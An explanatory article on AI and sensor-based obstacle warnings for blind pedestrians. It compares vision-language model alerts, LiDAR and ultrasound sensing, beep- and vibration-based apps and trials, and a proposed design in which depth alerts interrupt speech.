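A large model, such as GPT-4o, annotated the pictures, first classifying each scene as safe or hazardous. For a hazardous scene, it received the recorded details and wrote an alert giving the obstacle, its direction and its distance in steps, then an instruction for avoiding it. The photographs came with the hazard's type and position in the picture but not its distance, so the distances in their alerts are estimates.

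Five people checked 200 of GPT-4o's annotations. They accepted a distance if it was within two steps of the right answer, and the dataset assumes 0.65 m per step. An alert that put a pit three steps away could therefore pass if the pit was anywhere from 0.65 to 3.25 m away. With that tolerance, 93.5% of the alerts were correct. Of the annotations with correct alerts, 77% also had reasonable instructions, which is about 72% of all those checked. Some of the bad instructions sent the user off the pavement and into the road to get round a hazard.

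Automatic checks compared each alert with the picture and each instruction with the alert, and flagged doubtful annotations for a person to correct. An instruction to step into the road could pass both checks because it avoids the hazard on the pavement.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the annotating model copied examples from its prompt. When an example read "3 steps front-left", the model repeated that distance and direction for unrelated scenes. Replacing the number with "x" and listing several directions raised the share of reasonable instructions from 61% to 77%.

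### How often "safe" was wrong

The Nagoya project then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the mixture of photographs and Unity scenes. According to the Hugging Face model card, *HAG-Qwen2.5-VL-7B-RU*, the training used LoRA, which learns a small set of adjustments instead of changing all the model's weights. The prompt states that a blind person is walking straight ahead. The model must either report that the path is safe or give exactly one alert and one instruction. This format stops it from listing a car and a bicycle before the obstacle, though its one alert could still be about the car instead of the obstacle.

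The project tested the model on 426 photographs. The card gives rates instead of counts, but only a split of 254 hazardous scenes and 172 safe ones fits those rates.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hazardous scenes called safe (of 254) | Safe scenes flagged as hazardous (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42 | 42 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 53 | 24 |
| Fine-tuned | 18 | 41 |

After fine-tuning, the model detected 24 more hazardous scenes with no increase in false alarms. This is a real improvement, unlike the gains elsewhere that came from a model answering "yes" more often. The fine-tuned model still classified 7% of the hazardous scenes as safe.

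The card does not break down the 18 misses by type or distance. If the test photographs had the same mix of hazards as the 2025 dataset, about 14 of the 254 would show a hanging object, so the model could have missed them all and still reached this recall. A scene also counts as caught whenever the model raises an alert, even if the alert names the wrong obstacle.

A second language model graded the wording of the alerts and instructions against the references, without seeing the pictures. The published percentages imply that it graded the wording only for the 236 hazardous scenes the first model had caught. Of those, 130 scored at least 8 out of 10, which is about half of all the hazardous scenes.

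If only one view in ten contained a hazard and the error rates stayed the same, a "safe" answer would be wrong about 1% of the time, but about 70% of the alerts would be false. A finished aid could stay silent when the answer was "safe", so that it never told a walker outright that the path was clear.

The card warns against relying on the model for navigation. The model covers single daytime pictures, and its distances are rough. A hazard message took 2.65 seconds on a workstation. Someone walking at 1 m/s would take about four steps in that time, so an alert about a pit four steps away would be ready as they reached it.

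### What a distance sensor adds

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, explains that the pulse covers the distance twice, so

distance = speed × time / 2.

Sound travels at about 343 m/s, so an echo from a post 2 m away returns in about 12 milliseconds. LiDAR sensors, which some phones have, time reflected light instead of sound and produce a depth map, an image that records the distance to each point.

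A depth map records only distance, so an unlit obstacle can register as clearly as a car with its headlights on. This would help in a scene like the one where WalkVLM-LR failed. In AppleVis' *EyeGuide Vision*, the developer of a free iPhone app advertises LiDAR obstacle warnings that work in complete darkness. Phone LiDAR also reaches only about 5 m, so a car across the street would not be reported instead of a post at the walker's feet.

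An app that measures distance can still miss the nearest object if it ignores objects of that type. *InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an iPhone app that announces one object at a time, choosing the nearest from a list of object types and giving its direction and LiDAR distance. By default, the list contains people, five kinds of vehicle and traffic lights, so the app would announce a car 4 m away but not a bollard 1 m away.

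Users can add other types. The version that runs on the phone recognises only the 80 COCO categories, which don't include bollards. A version that sends pictures to a server can look for bollards or construction barriers, but returns a result only about once every three seconds.

InSight uses an object detector instead of a VLM. Twenty-one visually impaired people, three of them blind, walked unfamiliar routes with each of its two versions and with Apple Maps. Both versions did better than Apple Maps on every measure, including collisions, and participants reached the destination on 86% of walks with the server version. The researchers tested each system in a different area of the city, so differences between the routes may have contributed to these results, although the routes were matched for length and number of turns.

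### Mobilio's beeps

Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard University, steers the user without naming objects. The user wears the phone on the chest and carries a cane, according to Harvard SEAS's August 2026 announcement, *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*.

1. A vision model labels the pavement, crossings and road in the camera picture. Raymond Liu, who led the research, trained it on pictures taken by pedestrians, because most street datasets come from cars and lead models to misread what a walker sees.
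2. The app combines these labels with GPS, the phone's motion sensors and, if the phone has it, LiDAR.
3. It plans a path, much as a small self-driving vehicle would.
4. Beeps from the left or right tell the user which way to steer. The app measures how closely the person follows them and adjusts the pattern and pitch to suit.

This sequence doesn't use a VLM or produce a message that could put things in the wrong order. An obstacle affects the beeps only if the planned path has to go round it, so even a bright car parked on the far side of the road would not change them.

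Nine blind people and five with low vision tested a cane with Mobilio and a cane with Google Maps. They walked an outdoor route 13% faster on average with Mobilio and needed about 72% fewer spoken corrections, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026). On an indoor obstacle course, they touched obstacles 41% less often with Mobilio but took about 17% longer.

The indoor result is the relevant one for near hazards, and it is encouraging. Google Maps does not detect obstacles, so the test in effect compared a cane alone with a cane plus Mobilio. Some of the benefit may have come from walking more slowly. Neither announcement specifies whether a cane tap counted as a contact, which matters because a cane is meant to find things by touch. The researchers plan to test the app in more places, and the press release lists weather and long-term use among the topics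 still to be studied.

### Warnings based on time to collision

The best evidence from daily life comes from a trial of a collision-warning device that does not name objects or measure distance. Shrinivas Pundlik and colleagues at the Schepens Eye Research Institute in Boston published the trial in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, and Physician's Weekly reported it in detail. The wearer has a video camera on the chest and a vibrating band on each wrist. The device estimates the time to collision from the relative motion between the wearer and nearby obstacles, and the bands vibrate when the risk is high.

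A camera can estimate this time without knowing how far away anything is, because an object on a collision course grows in the picture. If its width is s₁ in one frame and s₂ in another taken Δt seconds later, the time left is about

T = Δt / (s₂/s₁ − 1).

Suppose a walker moves at 1 m/s towards a post 2 m away. Half a second later the post is 1.5 m away and looks a third wider, so T = 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 seconds. A parked car 20 m away grows by only 2.6% in the same half second, which gives 19.5 seconds. The post is more urgent, even if the car fills more of the picture. An approaching bicycle is also treated as more urgent, because its own speed makes it grow faster in the picture. When the walker stands still in a queue, nothing grows and the device gives no alert.

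Thirty-one people who were blind or had severely impaired sight used the device for four weeks. Most also used a long cane. The device had an active mode and a silent mode, which recorded hazards without giving warnings. Researchers used the recordings to count contacts per 100 true hazards per hour. The median was 13.8 in silent mode and 9.3 in active mode. After adjusting for eyesight, age of onset and history of falls, Pundlik and colleagues estimated a 37% reduction (95% confidence interval 27% to 46%).

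This is stronger evidence than a short obstacle course offers, because the same people met ordinary hazards over several weeks, with and without alerts. But the count includes only events that the device detected. If the camera missed a thin branch, walking into it would not count in either mode. The 37% reduction therefore applies only to hazards the device detected, and the reduction in all collisions may have been smaller.

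The trial was double-masked, though participants could presumably feel whether their wristbands vibrated. Collisions in silent mode may also have made them walk more carefully. No serious adverse events occurred. Pundlik is a named inventor on a patent for the technology.

### Joining a depth sensor to a VLM

None of these trials shows that adding a VLM prevents collisions. However, a VLM can describe what triggered an alert, which a vibration cannot, and a few prototypes combine VLMs with vibration alerts.

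The robot guide dog by Liu and colleagues uses its VLM when something comes too close. It normally follows its own route planner, but if the LiDAR in a phone on the user's chest detects an obstacle too close to the person, the phone's command to brake or turn replaces the planner's. Six blindfolded sighted people walked a corridor with five obstacles, two of them hanging.

| Condition | Collisions per walk | Time |
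|---|---|---|
| Feeling the way without help | 3.33 | 41.5 s |
| Robot alone | 2.00 | 36.2 s |
| Robot and chest phone | 1.33 | 52.2 s |

Across the six people, the phone reduced collisions from 12 to 8, but these are small numbers to rely on. The VLM's contribution is unknown, because the phone could steer the robot without it and no condition left out only the speech. That contribution may be small for hanging obstacles, because the VLM receives its picture from the robot's low camera, which missed the lamp in the corridor. The system could steer the user round a lamp and then describe a different object, such as a cabinet.

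ForeSightGuide, by Wang and colleagues, also separates fast steering from slow speech, but it uses software to estimate distance from an ordinary picture. It tracks people and vehicles, predicts where they will move, and gives the VLM a written list of the remaining hazards with their distances, ranked by urgency. Without this list, the semantic similarity between the system's messages and the references fell from 0.749 to 0.673, a slightly larger drop than without the mask. This suggests that distances in text help a VLM write better guidance, though the score does not measure whether it named more near hazards.

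The user wears a robotic arm that pulls them along a safe path between spoken messages. In a walking test, the arm gave directions every 0.65 seconds and the VLM gave instructions every three seconds. ChatGPT judged 71% of the arm's directions and 84% of the VLM's instructions to be right. A pull in the wrong direction is harder to ignore than a wrong spoken instruction.

A simpler design is *VisionAId* (2026), an Android app that estimates depth 7 to 15 times a second and looks for the nearest point in a vertical strip down the middle of the picture. Near alerts come from this depth estimate alone, so they don't have to wait one to three seconds for the VLM's reply. The VLM, Gemini Flash, runs in the cloud and describes the scene only when the user asks. The prototype NaviGPT, in *Enhancing the Travel Experience for People with Visual Impairment* (2025), similarly combines LiDAR and vibration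 with replies from a language model.

### How a near alert could interrupt speech

Commercial assistants generally lack priority hazard interrupts, and there appears to be no published trial in which a depth alert cut off a VLM's speech for blind walkers. The parts exist separately, and they could fit together like this:

1. The depth sensor checks the space the walker is about to enter, from the ground to above head height, about ten times a second. The software removes the ground and the user's own cane.
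2. It divides the distance to the nearest remaining object by the closing speed to get the time to contact.
3. If two readings in a row fall below the limit, the device vibrates and stops any speech at once.
4. It speaks one or two words that need no VLM, such as "stop" or "head height".
5. It sends the current picture to the VLM with the measured distance and direction, and asks only what the object is.
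6. It speaks the name if the object is still in the way. It then discards the interrupted description, because the walker has moved since the VLM wrote it.

The limit has to leave the walker time to react. Suppose two readings take 0.2 seconds, and the walker needs a second to respond and then half a metre to stop. At 1 m/s, the warning has to start at 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 m, which is within range of a phone's LiDAR. If a bicycle approaches at 5 m/s, the gap closes at 6 m/s and the warning has to start at 7.7 m, beyond the LiDAR's range. The camera would have to detect the bicycle instead, perhaps by estimating time to collision as Pundlik's device does.

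The smart cane in *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) varies its alerts by distance. Beyond 150 cm, it gives only spoken alerts. It vibrates for closer obstacles, and below 50 cm it gives half-second pulses with almost no gap between them. Someone walking at 1 m/s covers the last 50 cm in half a second, so the earlier vibrations matter more.

Blind participants in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) preferred words such as "near" or "coming up" to exact distances, which they found hard to picture while moving. Respondents to the Nagoya team's surveys favoured step counts, so users may need a choice between the two. The robot study's participants also liked to hear about an obstacle twice, once at a distance and again close up. An interrupt suits this preference, since the VLM can mention the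 obstacle early and the sensor can trigger the second alert.

Other prototypes have not been tested as complete systems. *OpenGlass* (2026) describes glasses with interruptible speech, but they mainly answer questions, and the paper states that the design cannot ensure safety at street crossings, in dense crowds or near moving vehicles. LLM-Glasses use a language model to choose directions and convey them as taps on the skin. According to the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), their developers tested the tap patterns, the guided paths and the model's decisions separately, not as one system with blind users.

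### False alarms, glass, kerbs and price

A system that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. If one reading in a thousand wrongly indicated a hazard, the user would get 36 false alarms an hour. Sounding the alarm only after two such readings in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms if the errors were random, but many are not. For example, a shiny shopfront can cause wrong readings for as long as the walker is passing it.

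Correct distance readings can also be useless as warnings. In a narrow corridor, the walls on both sides are within range, and in a queue, so is the person straight ahead. In their benchmark VIABench, Liu and colleagues instruct models to disregard white canes and guide dogs. A rule that reports the nearest point would need the same exception, or it would trigger on every sweep of the cane.

Clear glass causes the opposite error. Most of a LiDAR's light passes through it, so the sensor may measure the wall behind a glass door. Ultrasound reflects off glass, which is a reason to include both LiDAR and ultrasound. Thin objects are also hard to detect. *Sight Guide* (2025), which describes a wearable built for a race between assistive devices, reports that the device's stereo camera could not reliably detect thin poles. The device therefore gained a time-of-flight sensor, and the stereo camera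 now fills in the points that sensor misses.

A drop is harder to detect than an obstacle because nothing comes closer to the sensor; the ground is just farther away than it should be. For a sensor 1.3 m up, the straight-line distance to level ground 2 m ahead is 2.39 m. If there is a 15 cm drop before that point, the reading rises by about 28 cm. Tilting the sensor up by just under 4 degrees produces the same change, and a phone on a walking person's chest can easily sway that much. Software must correct for the phone's tilt before it can find a kerb. A wearable from Shanghai Jiao Tong University checks the ground at intervals to detect sunken as well as hanging obstacles, Physics World reported in 2025.

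Its developers, Jian Tang and colleagues, also found that directional sounds conveyed information faster than spoken instructions. But any sound competes with traffic noise. Bone-conduction headphones, like those in InSight, leave the ears open, though they don't make the beeps or speech less distracting. Vibration avoids this problem, and the Sight Guide team found that people navigated faster and more accurately with vibration than with audio.

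Constant sensing also takes computing power, which drains the battery. VisionAId first ran an object detector and a depth model on every frame, but mid-range phones managed less than one frame a second, so the detector was dropped. Calling the VLM only after an alert saves much more computing power. With 20 alerts an hour, the VLM runs 20 times instead of the 1,200 times it would run if called every three seconds.

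Dedicated sensors are expensive for what they do. *From White Canes to Edge AI* lists the Miniguide, an ultrasonic device that signals the nearest obstacle by vibration or sound, at $399, and the infrared Tom Pouce at $700 to $1,000. An app such as EyeGuide Vision is free to anyone who already has an iPhone with LiDAR. InSight's server version, the one that can recognise a bollard, also needs an internet connection and a professional graphics card in the server.
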